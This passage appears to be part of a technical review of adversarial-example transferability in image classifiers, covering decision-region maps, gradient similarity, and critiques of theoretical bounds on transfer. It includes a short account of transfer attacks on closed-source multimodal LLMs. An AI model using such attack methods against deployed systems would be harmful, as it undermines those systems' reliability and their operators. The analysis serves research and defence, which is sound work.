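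All five patches were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. This is surprising to first order, because VGG-16's gradient is within about two degrees of perpendicular to each other network's gradient. The patches were also narrower in the opposite direction, in which VGG-16 should at first become more confident of the right answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image moves, which makes the outline of a patch depend on more than the gradient at its centre.

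An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct patch, and since the outlines nearly coincide, a step well past one of them passes the others too. However, VGG-16's patch contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label. The other networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example inside it fools only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggested that such holes may be why adversarial examples with very small perturbations exist but transfer poorly.

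A hole that appears in a two-dimensional slice of a decision region may not be a hole in the full input space. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) drew loops through four points to which a network gives the same class, then tried to fill each loop with a surface on which the network gives that class at every sampled point. This worked in all 800 tests of one series on two newer ImageNet networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T. A surface that bulges out of Liu and colleagues' plane could therefore probably fill a loop around VGG-16's hole. The hole could still be part of an isolated pocket that the correct region completely encloses, because in three or more dimensions a surface can pass around such a pocket.

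Targeted attacks are harder because the example has to land in the region of one particular wrong label. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange", but farther out the labels differed even among the ResNets. The plane contained 9 labels for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so for any given network, the plane contains no successful targeted example for at least 97.9% of them. One-step targeted attacks, which search only along a line, usually failed even on the source model.

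Multi-step attacks can leave the plane. With a root-mean-square change of about 23 per colour value, they made the source network give the chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, with a change of about 30, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images. They also mapped a plane through one such example, made by attacking every network except ResNet-101. The regions where the four attacked networks gave the chosen label nearly coincided, and ResNet-101's region was much smaller but had almost the same centre. A targeted example can therefore transfer if it lands close enough to that common centre, while an untargeted one can land almost anywhere outside the correct label's region.

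### Planes through three images

Liu and colleagues' untargeted maps all show one plane around one image. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used a broader measure. They drew three CIFAR-10 images at random and mapped the plane through them, where most points are blends of the three images. The score for two models is the share of points that both assign to the same class, averaged over 500 such planes with 2,500 points each.

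They trained each architecture several times from different random starting weights. The table gives the agreement between runs for three training methods: the common optimisers Adam and SGD, and SGD with SAM, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
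| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Wider convolutional networks had more similar decision regions from one training run to the next. Different convolutional architectures also had similar regions, but the vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer (which uses only fully connected layers) and a plain fully connected network differed from them and from one another. Training one network to match another's outputs made their regions more alike.

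Agreement broke down in networks barely large enough to fit their training data. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. Near the width at which the network could just fit the data, the plane split into many small regions that changed from run to run. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) repeated the region count and found closely matching results.

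Somepalli and colleagues concluded that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but have very different decision boundaries. The accuracies in their table do not support the claim of similar predictions, because if one model is right on 95.3% of test images and the other on 75.5%, they must disagree on at least 19.8%. Some of the difference between architectures may therefore be a difference in accuracy, which the score does not correct for. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the usual baseline for ordinary inputs, where two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance. Accuracy does not explain everything, though, because the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less consistent from run to run.

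Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, removed most of this problem by comparing 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, including vision transformers and newer convolutional networks. For each pair, they took 5,000 test images and kept those that both models classified correctly. They ran a 50-step attack in each direction with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and averaged the two success rates. The table converts their results from natural logarithms back to percentages.

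| Models compared | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random start | 69% | 67% |
| Same architecture, different learning rate and similar settings | 57% | 68% |
| Same architecture, different training regime | 26% | 31% |
| Different architectures, average of all 69 models | 15% | 15% |

As in the plane scores, runs of one architecture are much more alike than different architectures. However, the largest drop comes from the training regime, meaning the choice of data augmentation or of learning without labels. The 15% is not purely an effect of architecture, because the 69 architectures also differ in how their developers trained them, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledged. They also found that the first layer mattered about as much as other basic components. When they sorted the networks into ten groups by transfer, the convolutional network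 ConvNeXt-Tiny was in the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

These figures are transfer rates, so they are not independent evidence that boundary similarity causes transfer. Hwang and colleagues used transfer to measure similarity partly because they considered the geometric measures unreliable. The search for minimum distances often failed to converge, and the plane score varied with the choice of images. For ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T, the standard deviation of the average score was 4.5 percentage points with ten planes and 1.5 points with 100. If the planes are independent, a single plane's score has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Averaging over 500 planes makes this error manageable, but it is large for conclusions drawn from a single plane, such as the one around the anemone fish.

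### What lines and planes miss

The plane scores are also too coarse for adversarial perturbations. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by a root mean square of 0.3 per colour value are about 17 apart in l2 distance. A 50 by 50 grid covering this distance and a small margin has points about 0.4 apart. Yet Paiton and colleagues found that a step of 0.25 in the closest adversarial direction was enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every CIFAR-10 image. A boundary could therefore move by more than its distance from an image without changing the label of any grid point.

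The score can also hide changes that are visible on the grid, because most points are far from any boundary. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* counts only the grid cells where the label changes. Its Jaccard distance is the fraction of these boundary cells that only one of the two models has. If a straight boundary crosses a 50 by 50 grid and a second model's boundary lies one cell to the side, the models agree on 98% of the points but share no boundary cells, so the Jaccard distance is 1, its maximum.

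Random planes also mostly miss adversarial directions. By the rule for random subspaces in the last section, the steepest slope within a random plane is typically about 1/39 of the full slope on CIFAR-10. Planes through images of different classes are not random, but they aren't chosen to contain adversarial directions either. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was much more curved within the subspaces of their adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, and the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks was also smaller in random subspaces. Two models can therefore look more alike in a random plane than they are in the directions an attacker would search.

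Zeng and colleagues' distances also show that a model's boundary can be farther away in natural directions without being farther away in the adversarial directions that attacks use. In natural directions, the boundaries of two vision transformers were 82 and 83 intensity levels away, compared with 66 and 68 for two Inception networks. In adversarial directions, the transformers' boundaries were closer on average, at 24 and 26 levels compared with 26 and 34 for the Inception networks.

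Far from the data, the maps carry even less information. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled pixels, they found large uniform regions, and each network had its own default classes. DenseNet, for example, called nearly all images of random pixels birds. They proved that such uniformity is inevitable for sufficiently smooth networks. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n per unit of l2 distance, where n is the number of inputs, its output on an image of random pixels is within t of its median with probability at least

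1 − L exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

This guarantee probably does not apply to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. If a step of 0.25 lowers the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to below one half, L must be at least about 110, which makes the bound negative for t = 0.1. So although the uniform regions exist, the theorem probably does not explain them.

Models can also agree on ordinary data and disagree elsewhere. On Tramèr and colleagues' XOR dataset, a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate but had different adversarial examples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes an experiment that generated 168 images for each pair of image classifiers, designed to make the two models give opposing labels, and asked people to choose between the labels. These images need not be close to any natural photograph, so they do not measure transfer.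 They do show that one can search for disagreements that ordinary test images would rarely reveal.

Even models that represent images in nearly the same way can draw different boundaries. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared adversarially trained models whose representations were almost identical and found that their predictions still differed widely. On most measures, the representations were even more similar for the images on which the models disagreed. The paper therefore suggests looking for the difference in the final classifier layers, which turn representations into classes.

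*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) links differences of this kind to transfer. It trained a small "student" network to imitate several "teacher" networks and used the student as the source model. Near the input, the student's boundary aligned with the teachers'. Farther out, the teachers' correct regions extended widely, while the student's was small and almost circular. One-step attacks from the student transferred very well, but its multi-step attacks transferred less well than those from an ensemble of models. The paper attributes this to multi-step attacks traveling farther from the input, to places where the student never learned the teachers' boundaries. That is doubtful if both attacks had the same l-infinity budget, because the one-step fast gradient sign method already moves every pixel by the full amount allowed. More likely, repeated steps follow details of the loss that only the student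 has, as Wu and colleagues' work on averaged gradients suggests.

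## What do gradient similarity and smoothness guarantee about transfer?

Similar gradients and nearby decision boundaries tend to accompany transfer, but experiments cannot establish how much transfer a given similarity guarantees. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved a lower and an upper bound on the probability of transfer. Both bounds depend on how similar the two models' input gradients are and how quickly those gradients change with the input.

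### Why similarity needs smoothness

Let Jₛ and Jₜ be the losses of the source and target models. Yang and colleagues took S_min and S_max to be the smallest and largest cosines between the two input gradients over every possible input and every label. They called a model β-smooth if moving the input by a distance c changes its gradient by a vector of length at most βc. A linear loss has β = 0. For a perturbation r no longer than ε, smoothness limits the error of the first-order approximation:

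|J(x + r, y) − J(x, y) − r · g| ≤ βε²/2.

Low cosine similarity between two models' gradients does not by itself limit transfer. Two decision boundaries could both run upwards in a fine zigzag, with edges of length h at 45 degrees to the vertical. If one leans left wherever the other leans right, the models' gradients are perpendicular at every height. Yet the boundaries are never more than 1.41h apart, and shrinking h brings them together without changing any angle. When h is small, almost every step that crosses one boundary also crosses the other. Smoothness excludes this case, because a gradient of length B that turns by 90 degrees from one edge to the next requires a β of at least 2B/h.

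In the theorems, P(transfer) is the probability, over all inputs, that both models classify an input correctly before the attack and misclassify it afterwards. In the hypothetical example in the first section, this is 240 of 1,000 images, or 24%, although the transfer rate is 40%.

### A ceiling on transfer

The ceiling uses four more quantities. Let ξₛ and ξₜ be the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, let B be the greatest length of either model's input gradient, and let ℓ_min be the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on an unaltered input. For an untargeted attack with an l2 budget of ε, the theorem is

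P(transfer) ≤ (ξₛ + ξₜ) / D, where D = ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²,

as long as D is positive. A larger S_max, a larger β or a longer gradient makes D smaller and so raises the ceiling.

The proof starts from the fact that no step can go far along two gradients that point in different directions. Let uₛ and uₜ be the two gradients scaled to length 1. The smaller of two numbers is at most their average, so

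min(r · uₛ, r · uₜ) ≤ ½ r · (uₛ + uₜ) ≤ ½ ε‖uₛ + uₜ‖₂ = ε√((1 + uₛ · uₜ)/2).

Since both gradients have norm at most B, a step of length ε raises at least one of the two linearised losses by at most εB√((1 + S_max)/2).

Now suppose that r fools both models, and that the source gives the wrong label a. At the altered input, the source's loss for the right label y must be at least its loss for a. By smoothness, the loss for y is at most Jₛ(x, y) + r · gₛ + βε²/2. The loss for a was at least ℓ_min before the attack, and the step can lower it by at most εB + βε²/2. Therefore

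Jₛ(x, y) + r · gₛ ≥ ℓ_min − εB − βε²,

and the same inequality holds for the target with its own loss and gradient. For at least one of the models, r · g is at most εB√((1 + S_max)/2), so that model's loss on the unaltered input must be at least D.

An example can therefore transfer only if one of the models already had a loss of D or more before the attack. Losses are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, a source model with average loss ξₛ has a loss of D or more on at most a fraction ξₛ/D of the inputs. Adding the corresponding fraction for the target model gives the theorem.

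### One step against several models

The first inequality in this proof limits how much protection a system can gain from combining dissimilar models. If two models' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step in the direction halfway between them raises each loss by √½, or about 71%, of the increase from an equally long step along that model's own gradient. This joint gain falls to zero only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

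With N perpendicular gradients of equal length, one step can gain 1/√N of the full increase on every model, which is 45% for five models and 10% for a hundred. This is the same cube diagonal as in the count of gradient-aligned directions, where many perpendicular steps shared one gradient. If every pair of gradients instead has a cosine of s, the gain is

√((1 + (N − 1)s)/N).

With s = 0.02, it is 17% for a hundred models and never drops below √0.02, or 14%, however many models there are.

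These figures are for an l2 budget. Under an l-infinity budget, the cosine does not determine the joint gain. For example, two gradients are perpendicular if one is zero on the left half of an image and the other is zero on the right half, yet a single sign step achieves the full increase on both models.

An attacker who has only the source model does not know the target's gradient, so they cannot choose a direction between the two gradients. If they step along the source's gradient, the gain on the target, relative to a step along the target's own gradient, equals the cosine. When the cosine is 0.02, that is 2%, compared with 71% for a step midway between the gradients. The theorem's proof does not depend on this limitation. It covers every perturbation that fools both models, including those made with full access to both, so the theorem bounds the existence of shared adversarial examples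 more than the success of transferred ones.

The same proof gives a tighter upper bound for a single l2 step along the source's gradient. The step raises the target's linearised loss by at most εB S_max (if S_max is not negative), so the example can fool the target only if the target's original loss was at least ℓ_min − εB(1 + S_max) − βε². By Markov's inequality, the probability of fooling the target is at most ξₜ divided by that threshold.

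### Numbers in the ceiling

Suppose both models give the true class of every unaltered input a probability of 99%. Each model's average loss is then 0.01, and ℓ_min is at least 4.6 because no wrong label has a probability above 1%. The table uses β = 0, the most favourable value. εB is the largest first-order rise in loss that a direct attack can cause.

| εB | Identical gradients, any perturbation | Cosine 0.02, any perturbation | Cosine 0.02, one step along the source's gradient |
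|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | no bound | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| 3 | no bound | no bound | 0.7% |

For arbitrary perturbations, the similarity of the gradients hardly matters. The bound fails at εB = 2.3 when the gradients are identical and at 2.7, a budget only 17% larger, when they are nearly perpendicular. An attack on just one of these models cannot succeed until εB reaches 2.3. The entries in the first two rows are small because neither model is vulnerable at those budgets, however similar their gradients are.

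The last column is more useful because the ceiling for a single transferred step holds until almost twice the budget at which direct attacks start to work. But this assumes β = 0. If a gradient of length B changed by 250% over a step of length ε, roughly as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's networks, βε² would be at least 2.5εB. The single-step ceiling would then fail at a budget only about 28% above the one at which direct attacks start to work.

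The perturbation budgets ordinarily used in tests are far beyond this range. An l2 step of 0.25 was enough to fool Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every CIFAR-10 image. If such a step fools a model that was 99% confident, 2εB and βε² must add up to at least 4.6 at that length. The smallest l-infinity budget that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, which allows an l2 length of 0.55. At that length, the terms subtracted from ℓ_min in the theorem total at least 8.7, so D is negative for any cosine above zero.

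The theorem also depends on ℓ_min, a minimum over all the data, so if either model makes a single mistake with 99% confidence, ℓ_min drops to 0.01 and D becomes negative at almost any budget. One can fix this by excluding the inputs where such mistakes occur and adding their share, q, to the upper bound.

Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound of the same form for targeted attacks, in which ℓ_min is the smallest loss for the chosen wrong label t over the entire input space. That space includes genuine images of class t, on which a good classifier's loss for t is nearly zero. As stated, the targeted theorem therefore gives no bound for any classifier that recognises class t confidently. Taking the minimum only over images of the other classes, as the untargeted theorem does, makes the bound meaningful.

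### A floor under transfer

For the floor, suppose that the attack fools the source with probability at least 1 − α, and let ηₛ and ηₜ be the two models' error rates on unaltered inputs. The proof compares a distance that a successful attack must have covered on the source with a distance that is enough to fool the target. For each model, let a(x) be its lowest loss for any wrong label at the altered input, minus its loss for the right label at the original input. Then define

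cₛ = min over inputs of (aₛ(x) − βε²/2) / ‖gₛ‖₂,

cₜ = max over inputs of (aₜ(x) + βε²/2) / ‖gₜ‖₂.

If r fools the source, smoothness implies that r · uₛ is at least cₛ. If r · uₜ exceeds cₜ, smoothness implies that r fools the target.

The gradient similarity connects the two. Two unit vectors with a cosine of S differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2S), so r · uₜ is at least r · uₛ − ε√(2 − 2S_min). Yang and colleagues then used Markov's inequality to obtain, for untargeted attacks,

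P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (ηₛ + ηₜ) − [ε(1 + α) − cₛ(1 − α)]/(ε − cₜ) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − cₜ)] √(2 − 2S_min),

where ε must be larger than cₜ. The targeted version has the same form, with the signs of cₛ and cₜ reversed because the attacker wants the loss for t to fall.

They argued that cₜ is small in practice, so that the floor has the form C − k√(1 − S_min) with positive constants C and k, and therefore rises with the smallest cosine. Whether it ever rises above zero depends on C. Collecting terms makes this easier to check:

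P(transfer) ≥ [(1 − α)(cₛ − cₜ − ε√(2 − 2S_min)) − 2αε]/(ε − cₜ) − (ηₛ + ηₜ).

The theorem's lower bound on transfer can be positive only if cₛ − cₜ is greater than ε√(2 − 2S_min). Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, which makes the square root about 1.4. Since cₛ cannot exceed ε for an attack that ever succeeds, the bound is positive only if cₜ is below about −0.4ε. For that to hold, on every altered input the target must have a lower loss for some wrong label than it had for the right label on the original. At these cosines, the theorem therefore guarantees transfer only when the attack already fools the target on every input whose right label it originally gave at least 50% confidence.

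If cₜ is zero, as the argument about small cₜ suggests, S_min would have to exceed 0.5, so the two gradients would have to be less than 60 degrees apart at every input. No pair of models in Liu and colleagues' experiment comes near this even on average.

The theorem also fails a simpler check, in which the target is an exact copy of the source. Every adversarial example then transfers, so S_min = 1, but the theorem's lower bound is never above zero. This is because cₛ is the smallest value of a quantity with βε²/2 subtracted from its numerator, while cₜ is the largest value of the same quantity with βε²/2 added, so cₛ can never exceed cₜ. The bound is positive only when the target is considerably easier to fool than the source.

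Even then, the use of Markov's inequality weakens the result unnecessarily. Suppose cₛ = 0.9ε, cₜ = 0.2ε, S_min = 0.9, the attack always fools the source, and neither model makes errors on unaltered inputs. The formula guarantees that at least 32% of examples transfer. But r · uₜ is at least 0.9ε − 0.45ε = 0.45ε, which is more than the 0.2ε needed to fool the target, so every example transfers. Whenever the formula gives a positive lower bound, this comparison, one step earlier in the proof, gives a higher one, 1 − α − ηₛ − ηₜ.

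The other source of slack is the term ε√(2 − 2S_min), which allows for a perturbation that points as far against the target's gradient as the cosine permits. This is far too pessimistic for a step exactly along the source's gradient. With a cosine of 0.02, such a step moves the input 0.02ε along the target's gradient, but the inequality guarantees only −0.4ε.

The guarantee is weaker for steps that don't follow the source's gradient. If the source and target gradients are 88.9 degrees apart, a step is certain to raise the target's linearised loss only if it is less than 1.1 degrees from the source's gradient. A fast gradient sign step is about 37 degrees from that gradient if the derivatives are normally distributed, so the part of the step perpendicular to the gradient could lower the target's loss by more than the rest raises it. But there is no reason to expect the perpendicular part to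 oppose the target, so experiments, which measure typical cases, can find steady transfer where the theorem doesn't guarantee any.

### What the worst case over all inputs costs

S_min and S_max range over every point in the input space, including images of pure noise and labels that no one would assign. If the source's loss has a rounded peak anywhere in that space, its gradient is zero at the top and points in every direction around it. Very close to the peak, the target's gradient is nearly constant and usually not zero, so the cosine between the two gradients takes every value from −1 to 1. One such peak makes S_min = −1 and S_max = 1, and the theorems then give no information about how similar the gradients are on real images.

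The proofs use the gradients only at unaltered inputs, so one can replace both extremes with the smallest and largest cosines on real data with true labels, without changing any step. One can also exclude unusual inputs that make up a share q of the data and adjust the bound by q. But the proofs need smoothness along the whole path from the original input to the altered one.

ReLU networks are in common use, but their gradients jump where one linear piece meets the next, so no finite smoothness constant β holds over the whole input space. Strictly speaking, the theorems therefore do not apply to the ResNet-20 networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments, although they could still apply to networks with smooth units.

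### Local curvature instead of global smoothness

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced β with a measurable quantity based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at an input x. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the strongest curvature in any direction. For each model, they took the maximum of this eigenvalue over the data distribution and used it in a lower bound of the same form as Yang and colleagues'. They also took the smallest cosine between the models' gradients over the data distribution only, which removes the hilltop problem.

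The new curvature measure is never larger than β, so it shrinks the allowances in cₛ and cₜ and raises the lower bound. But the proof uses Taylor's theorem, which needs the curvature at some point along the step, and an adversarial step usually moves away from the data. If the loss curves more sharply between the original and altered images than at the original, the allowance is too small. The replacement is valid only if we also assume that curvature does not rise along the step.

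Their lower bound still uses the smallest cosine, although they measured the average over the data. Two models can have an average cosine of 0.3 and still have opposite gradients at one image, which would make the theorem's square root equal to 2. The average reasonably summarises typical behaviour, but the theorem does not connect it to transfer.

The lower bound suggests that attacks from a smoother source model should transfer better, because lower curvature raises cₛ. The theorems also tie smoothness to a smaller upper bound when both models are smooth. Both results can hold because a smaller β narrows the gap between the bounds. The first effect matters to an attacker, while a defender training an ensemble can use the second by making every member smooth.

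*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) treats the ceiling in a similar way for defenders. It replaces the common β and B with separate values for the two models. Splitting the last step of the proof above gives

P(transfer) ≤ ξₛ/Dₛ + ξₜ/Dₜ,

where Dₛ uses the source's gradient length and smoothness and Dₜ uses the target's. A defender controls only the target's term, and an attacker can choose a source for which the other term exceeds 1. The paper then substitutes local curvature for β. In a ceiling this substitution is riskier than in a descriptive comparison: a smaller curvature lowers the ceiling, and the true probability may lie above the lowered value unless the local measure also covers the curvature along the attack.

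### Comparing whole Jacobians

The gradient of the loss is a single vector, but a network with ten outputs has ten input gradients, one for each output. Together they form its Jacobian, and the loss gradient is a weighted sum of them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, compared the full Jacobians of two models f₁ and f₂. They allowed an affine map g, meaning a linear map plus a constant, to recombine the outputs of f₂, and defined the gradient matching distance as

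min over g of ‖∇f₁ − ∇(g ∘ f₂)‖,

averaged over the data in a norm that depends on the adversarial loss. The distance is zero if some remixing of the second model's outputs makes the two Jacobians identical.

Their first theorem gives this distance exactly when perturbations are so small that both models are linear over the step. It equals √(1 − q) times the size of the first model's Jacobian, where q is between 0 and 1. The value of q depends on how strongly attacks on one model affect the other, counting the strongest perturbation, then the strongest one perpendicular to it, and so on for all input dimensions. If all of these perturbations have suitably matching effects, q is 1.

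An ordinary transfer test uses only the strongest perturbation, and transfer on this test can be poor even when the gradient matching distance is zero. For example, the linear models f₁(x) = (10x₁, x₂) and f₂(x) = (x₁, 10x₂) have a gradient matching distance of zero, because rescaling the outputs turns one into the other. But the strongest attack on f₁ moves x₁, which changes the output of f₂ by only a tenth as much as moving x₂ would. The attack transfers poorly because the models weight the features differently, even though they depend on exactly the same ones.

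Liang and colleagues used the ratio in this example, the effect of a transferred attack divided by that of a direct one, as one of two practical measures. They crafted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10, a small set of photographs, and tested them on five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio was 0.32 to 0.35 for the three simplest networks and 0.54 and 0.61 for two ResNets. The ResNets' features were also the most useful for classifying STL-10, with 77% and 78% accuracy against 28% to 55% for the others, but the three simplest networks ranked differently by ratio than by accuracy. In a similar test with four text classifiers built on the language model BERT, the ratio ranged from 0.03 to 0.74, and its order matched that of accuracy after retraining, which ranged only from 84.1% to 89.3%. These are small samples, but higher ratios tended to go with higher accuracy in both images and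 text.

A second theorem connects matching gradients with matching outputs. It assumes that the difference between the two models is β-smooth and allows the data distribution to shift by a distance τ. If h is the typical difference between the outputs after the best remixing, the squared gradient difference is at most

3n(2h²/τ² + β²τ²),

where n is the number of inputs and h refers to the shifted data. Even with the best choice of τ, this is about 8.5nβh. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, β = 1 and outputs that differ by only 0.01, the gradients could still differ by a vector of length 16. Models that agree closely in their outputs can therefore have very different gradients as far as this theorem is concerned, which is consistent with the low cosines between accurate ImageNet networks.

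### Guarantees from the shape of the data

Yang and colleagues also proved a guarantee that involves no gradients. For two classes, suppose that each model's error rate is at most e, that the attack fools the source with probability at least 1 − α, and that the distribution of altered inputs differs from that of natural inputs by at most ρ in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. Then the attack fools the target with probability at least

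1 − α − 2e − ρ.

With α = 0.01, e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is 79%. The argument is that two accurate models usually agree on natural inputs, so if altered inputs are statistically similar to natural ones, the models must usually agree on those too.

The theorem guarantees nothing useful when a small perturbation never turns one class into another, because ρ is then too large. In that case, an input that fools the source must be either unnatural or a natural input that the source misclassifies. A natural input belongs to one of these two groups with probability at most e, but an altered input does so with probability at least 1 − α. So ρ must be at least 1 − α − e, and the guarantee is never above −e. The theorem is informative only for attacks that produce ambiguous inputs or inputs whose true label has changed, and these are not the adversarial examples that need explaining.

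Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, made the separation between classes an explicit assumption. They placed natural data on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and kept the classes at least 2λ apart, with perturbations shorter than λ. Each classifier in their model is a product f(x) = f_b(x)φ(x). For two classes, the factor f_b is positive near one class and negative near the other, and the second factor is

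φ(x) = (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G)),

where G is the classifier's approximation to the shape of the data, d(x, G) is the distance from x to G, and r is a constant.

On G, φ equals 1 and leaves the answer unchanged. Beyond a distance r, φ is negative and reverses the answer. If r = 0.5, then φ = −0.09 at a distance of 0.6 from G, and the classifier gives the wrong class with low confidence. A second classifier with the same G and r also reverses the answer there, even if its f_b is much less accurate. The model therefore accounts for the transfer of examples from inaccurate source models, such as some of those from Wu and colleagues' LeNet, which is hard to explain by boundary similarity.

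Chen and Liu proved that such off-manifold examples transfer even from an inaccurate source, and that the existence of transferable examples depends on the manifold's curvature. A circle illustrates why curvature could matter. If the data lie on a circle of radius 0.4, an inward step ends at most 0.4 from the circle, so with r = 0.5 it never changes the answer. An outward step can end at any distance from the circle. Chen and Liu suggested that this dependence on curvature is one reason transferred attacks succeed less often than other attacks on hidden models.

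The theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since transfer follows once two models have similar G and r. It also conflicts with evidence on random noise if G has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Almost all of a random perturbation would then point away from G, so noise should reverse answers about as well as a crafted perturbation of the same length. Szegedy and colleagues' first test of transfer, on MNIST, found noise much less effective. The theory can fit this result if G extends in most directions and leaves only a few that matter, but that leaves unexplained why separately trained models share those few directions.

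### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent bounds mostly replace the cosine with a general measure of disagreement between models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats source and target models as random draws from two distributions. It defines a risk that is low when an attack succeeds, and bounds the risk on target models by the sum of four terms: the highest risk on the sampled sources within a distance ρ of the adversarial example, a discrepancy between the two model distributions, a constant that grows with the size of the region considered, and a term that accounts for having only a sample of sources. The first term favours flat regions, where small changes to the example do not weaken the attack. An attacker can measure this term but not the discrepancy, which depends on the unknown target models. A flatter example therefore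 has a better transfer guarantee only if the discrepancy stays about the same.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar inequality for a single source. It defines the adversarial loss as the negative of the ordinary loss, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The target's average adversarial loss near the example is at most the sum of the source's adversarial loss, a flatness penalty and the largest gap between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. Suppose the source's ordinary loss is 10 and the target's is 0.1. The gap is 9.9, so with no flatness penalty the inequality only requires the target's adversarial loss to be at most −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, its actual value. An inequality of this kind holds however badly the attack transfers, because its last term grows with the difference between the two models' losses.

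The penalty combines the largest increase in adversarial loss near the example with the largest gradient norm there. It measures smoothness only around the altered image, whereas β would have to cover every image. An attacker can optimise the penalty, but the inequality does not establish that doing so makes the target more similar to the source.

For targeted attacks, *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a floor that holds over a whole population of target models. It generates images with extra content related to the target class, the "carrier". If γ is the margin by which an ideal model prefers the target class, and κ is a cap on the average discrepancy between real models and that ideal, the share of models that return the target class is at least

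1 − 2κ/γ²,

or zero if this is negative. With γ = 0.6, the guaranteed share is 44% for κ = 0.1 and 89% for κ = 0.02. The proof uses Markov's inequality again: a model returns the target class whenever its discrepancy is below γ²/2, and few models can exceed that if the average is low. Unlike the floor based on gradients, this one gives plausible numbers, but it assumes the cap on disagreement, and a strong carrier can make the image resemble the target class openly.

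*DRIFT* bounds transfer between filtered versions of one model by the squared cosine of their gradients, assuming that the models are smooth and their gradients bounded. But it allows l-infinity perturbations, and a step along the sign of the source's gradient can greatly raise another model's loss even if the two models' gradients are perpendicular. A small squared cosine therefore does not by itself guarantee low transfer for these attacks.

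*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the next step in an attack on commercial systems that process both images and text. It assumes that the gradients on the source and target are related closely enough to favour one method, which it calls cross-model gradient separation. It also assumes that the target's gradient is L-Lipschitz along both steps, the same condition as β-smoothness with L in place of β. If the better direction has a first-order advantage of m on the target, neither direction is longer than D, and the step size is η, Taylor's theorem guarantees an advantage of at least

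ηm − LD²η².

This is positive for a small enough η, and the paper proves such an advantage for one step from the same starting perturbation. The guarantee does not cover a full multi-step attack, because the two methods reach different images after the first step. Its main assumption also concerns the target's gradient, which an attacker on a closed system cannot inspect.

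## Does changing gradient similarity change transfer?

The theorems guarantee little at the cosines researchers measure, and correlations between cosine and transfer may be confounded. Models with similar gradients usually also share an architecture or a training recipe, and either could be what makes adversarial examples transfer. A more direct test is to train models so that their gradients become less similar. If transfer then falls, similarity looks more like a cause. But training seldom changes only one property. If it also makes a model harder to fool in general, the model will resist transferred examples however similar its gradients are to the source model's.

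### Pushing gradients apart

In 2019 Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed training several networks together as an ensemble, which combines its members' outputs, with a penalty for similar input gradients. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) adds

log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

to the ordinary training loss, where the sum runs over all pairs of members, so the most similar pair counts most. The penalty is lowest when the gradients oppose each other. Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three cannot all do so. The squared length of the sum of three unit vectors is 3 plus 6 times their average cosine, so that average cannot fall below −½. At this limit, no step raises all three losses to first order, although a step midway between two of the gradients still achieves half the full increase on both.

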